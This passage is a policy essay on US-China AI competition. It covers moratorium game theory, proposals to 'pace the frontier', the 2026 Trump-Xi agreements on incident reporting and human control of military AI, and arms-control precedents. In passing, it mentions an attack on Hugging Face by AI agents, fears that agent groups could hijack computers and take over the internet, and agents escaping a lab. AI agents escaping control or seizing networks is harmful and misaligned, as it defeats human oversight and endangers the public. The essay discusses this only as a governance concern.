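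Roussel and colleagues concede that there is limited room for a moratorium at present, but think it is growing because people see a loss of control as increasingly harmful. They cite open letters signed by leading researchers and a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which has itself called for a ban on superintelligence. In that poll, 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the finding. Letters and polls are weak evidence about what governments will do. Their model depends on how the people choosing for each state see the danger, and Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity (ChinaTechNews.com, *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026).

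The 15 per cent figure is also less certain than it looks. It rests partly on surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Those researchers were judging advanced AI in general, not comparing a race with a pause. The assumption that a pause removes all risk is also optimistic, since someone could break the pause in secret.

### Promising not to use a victory

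Patell and Guest start instead by asking how the United States, if it seemed likely to get far ahead, could convince frightened rivals that it would leave them alone.

A promise is informative only if a state with bad intentions would not make it. Suppose an aggressive president could gain 100 by using superior AI to crush China, and would lose 20 in reputation by breaking a promise not to. He would make the promise, wait until the AI was ready and then break it. A peaceful president would make the same promise, so China learns nothing from it. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A second problem, the type shift problem, is that the peaceful president may change his mind or leave office.

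One response is to raise the penalty for breaking a commitment. The more promising response is what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, a step that would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to destroy another state's independence. The measures they consider include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that govern how AI models behave, building hardware that can't run AI with certain abilities, and changing who has the authority to use such systems in war. Writing sovereignty into the governing documents would reassure Beijing only if it could check that the American military hadn't trained another model without the rule.

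Restraint of this kind would also make a moratorium easier. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, states are more willing to pause when the winner's advantage is smaller. The simple game gives the same result. If winning is worth 3 and losing −3, instead of 10 and −10, racing alone at a 2 per cent risk is worth −1, so a state that trusts its rival will hold back. The lower stakes change the game from a prisoner's dilemma into a matter of trust, even if neither state becomes more afraid of AI.

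### Calls to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. Asking for tools first makes sense if the world resembles the 10 per cent game, where each side would hold back if it could see the other doing so.

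In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. The first is that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a similar but more capable group of agents could cause a catastrophe. He worries that in 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

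He proposes three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic has committed itself to this.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

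Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, and that a coordinated effort to gain that time needn't end the United States' lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how quickly companies can use AI to improve AI. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still rejects a pause, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and wants the United States to keep its export controls while it talks to China.

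These aims are hard to reconcile. The best American model is about three months ahead of the best Chinese open-weight one, so the delay of a year or two that Amodei hopes for is four to eight times the lead. Even one 90-day wait could use up much of that lead, although the company's other research would continue. The United States can slow down by a year or two and stay ahead only if China slows down too, or if chip controls hold China back by the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks possible. Amodei is trying to get both, but the controls give China a reason not to cooperate.

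Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the plan. Karpf agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on everyone's speed would therefore suit Anthropic. But its rivals would be unlikely to welcome a plan that mainly kept them behind, and embedded evaluators would restrict Anthropic as well.

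The Trump administration was much less enthusiastic. In September Trump, whose slogan was "whoever wins AI wins", said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In November he rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", the same charge he had made against Anthropic a year earlier. But Amodei notes that the White House's own accord with the industry recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators.

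Beijing called the warnings fear-mongering, and commentators in its state press argued that pacing is a way to contain China. It is easy to draw that conclusion from Amodei's essays, because he ties pacing to export controls and to keeping China from developing powerful AI first. A treaty that fixed today's positions would also keep China in second place permanently.

But slower progress could also help the country that is behind, because a three-month lead matters much less when capability doubles once a year than when it doubles every three months. A Chinese government that feared an overwhelming American advantage would have good reason to want a limit at the frontier, as long as Chinese labs could keep working until they reached it. China's objection to pacing is therefore much stronger when pacing is combined with tighter chip controls.

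### What Trump and Xi agreed

The US and Chinese presidents met three times between May and November 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they agreed in Beijing in May to a new round of talks on AI safety. Their governments had held such talks once before, in Geneva in 2024. Later that year, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

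Just before Xi's state visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York on 20 September and proposed a system for reporting AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip controls. Xi and Trump approved the system in Washington that week and set up a regular dialogue on AI. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, an Associated Press article, that they also agreed their armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications.

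Trump and Xi discussed human control of AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

The two governments describe these results differently:

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
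| Next round | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Reporting channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control (November) | Both presidents agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions | Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always stays under human control |

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the September wording from both governments. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Beijing kept writing "AI". The difference matters little as long as Washington uses its new term for the whole field. Neither text defines an incident, which is a bigger problem. A lab whose agents escape for an hour might report it or decide that nothing serious had happened.

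The November difference is more important. Bessent described a commitment by both presidents. In *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), a Russian-language report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi calls on the two countries to prevent the risks of AI and keep it under human control. His appeal covers all AI, not just military AI, but it is not a commitment.

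Bessent also described the agreement's scope in two different ways. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI shouldn't act alone in "major military actions". A missile defence system that fires automatically would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

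None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes a dialogue about testing models and reporting incidents, with no commitment to slow down. Bessent presented the dialogue as compatible with competition. In the interview about Shenzhen, he said American labs must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

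The agreements could still be useful. A channel for reporting incidents would help most in a case like the Hugging Face one, where one government needs to tell the other quickly that it didn't order an attack. The channel costs almost nothing and gives neither side an advantage, which is probably why they could agree on it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in the title of *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the two governments should get used to talking before an emergency.

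Much of the goodwill was personal. Ng reports that Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". This illustrates the type shift problem, because Trump's term ends in January 2029 and his successor won't be bound by his friendship with Xi.

### Must a state be ahead before it can bargain?

Some supporters of an American lead see it as the way to reach an agreement on limits. They argue that a country that is far ahead can slow down without falling behind, and that a rival that can't win has less to lose by accepting limits. Critics answer that the attempt to get far ahead convinces the rival that an agreement is a trap. Bauschard (*The Race to What?*, 2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

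In the moratorium model, two states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, which supports the case for getting ahead first. But if the leader pauses once it is well ahead, the follower may race to overtake it, as in the Subversion world. The leader would then need both a lead and some way to stop the follower.

In the history of arms control, the best case for bargaining from strength is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The United States then had roughly 28,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000, yet they agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But the treaty didn't reduce either side's weapons, and each could check on the other from outside by looking for fallout. The two governments left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections.

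People also cite the 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet land-based medium-range missiles. The Soviet Union had refused to give up its missiles aimed at Europe until the United States deployed its own there. This is good evidence that a build-up can lead to a bargain, though Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power also made a large difference. But the United States had been behind in that class of missile and was catching up. Applied to AI, the precedent would give China a reason to close the gap before it negotiates.

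The clearest failure came in 1946, when one side was furthest ahead. Only the United States had atomic bombs, and it offered to hand control of atomic energy to an international authority, but it would destroy its bombs only after inspections were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed. The American monopoly didn't produce an agreement, but it wasn't necessarily the cause of the failure, because Stalin may have been determined to get a bomb whatever the terms.

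A lead can also make a country unwilling to bargain. When the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missiles in 1972, the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in numbers, but the United States was ahead in putting several warheads on one missile and kept that technology out of the agreement. Within a few years the Soviet Union deployed its own version, on larger missiles that could carry more warheads. Henry Kissinger, who had led the American negotiations, later regretted not having thought through the consequences.

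An agreement can also expose the weaker side's weaknesses, which gives it a further reason to avoid one. In the 1950s, inspections would have shown the Americans how few long-range missiles the Soviet Union had and where they were. In Chow's report, former American officials recommend AI safety talks with China because the talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read that recommendation too, and it may make them more wary of talks.

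The events of November 2026 are some evidence that competition doesn't prevent all cooperation. The United States restricted China's access to rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the presidents met and talked about AI anyway. But they agreed on nothing that would slow either country down, so we don't know whether an agreement that did could have survived the dispute over chips.

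On balance, the record doesn't support the idea that a state must be far ahead before it can bargain. The superpowers made their main agreement to limit long-range missiles in 1972, when they were roughly level. By then each could destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so neither expected to win by building more missiles. The agreement is consistent with the moratorium model, in which near-equality encourages racing, because the winner of a missile race would have gained little.

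Near-equality in AI should help if both governments expect only ordinary benefits from coming first, but it is dangerous if they think the winner could dominate the loser permanently. Washington encourages the second belief whenever it describes AI as a race with a winner, as does Beijing whenever it treats a slowdown as containment.

Verification is the harder problem for AI. Satellites could count missile silos, but they can't show what a data centre is training. The ban on biological weapons signed in 1972 is a discouraging precedent. It had no system of inspection, and the Soviet Union went on to employ tens of thousands of people in a secret weapons programme. Large AI training runs leave more physical traces than biological work does because they need many chips and a lot of electricity, but these traces show a project's size better than its purpose.

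Evaluators working inside AI companies could see much more, but neither China nor the United States is likely to admit the other's to firms like Moonshot or OpenAI. Until the two governments find inspectors both would accept, they can probably agree only on measures that require little of either side or are easy to observe from outside, such as reporting accidents and comparing safety tests.
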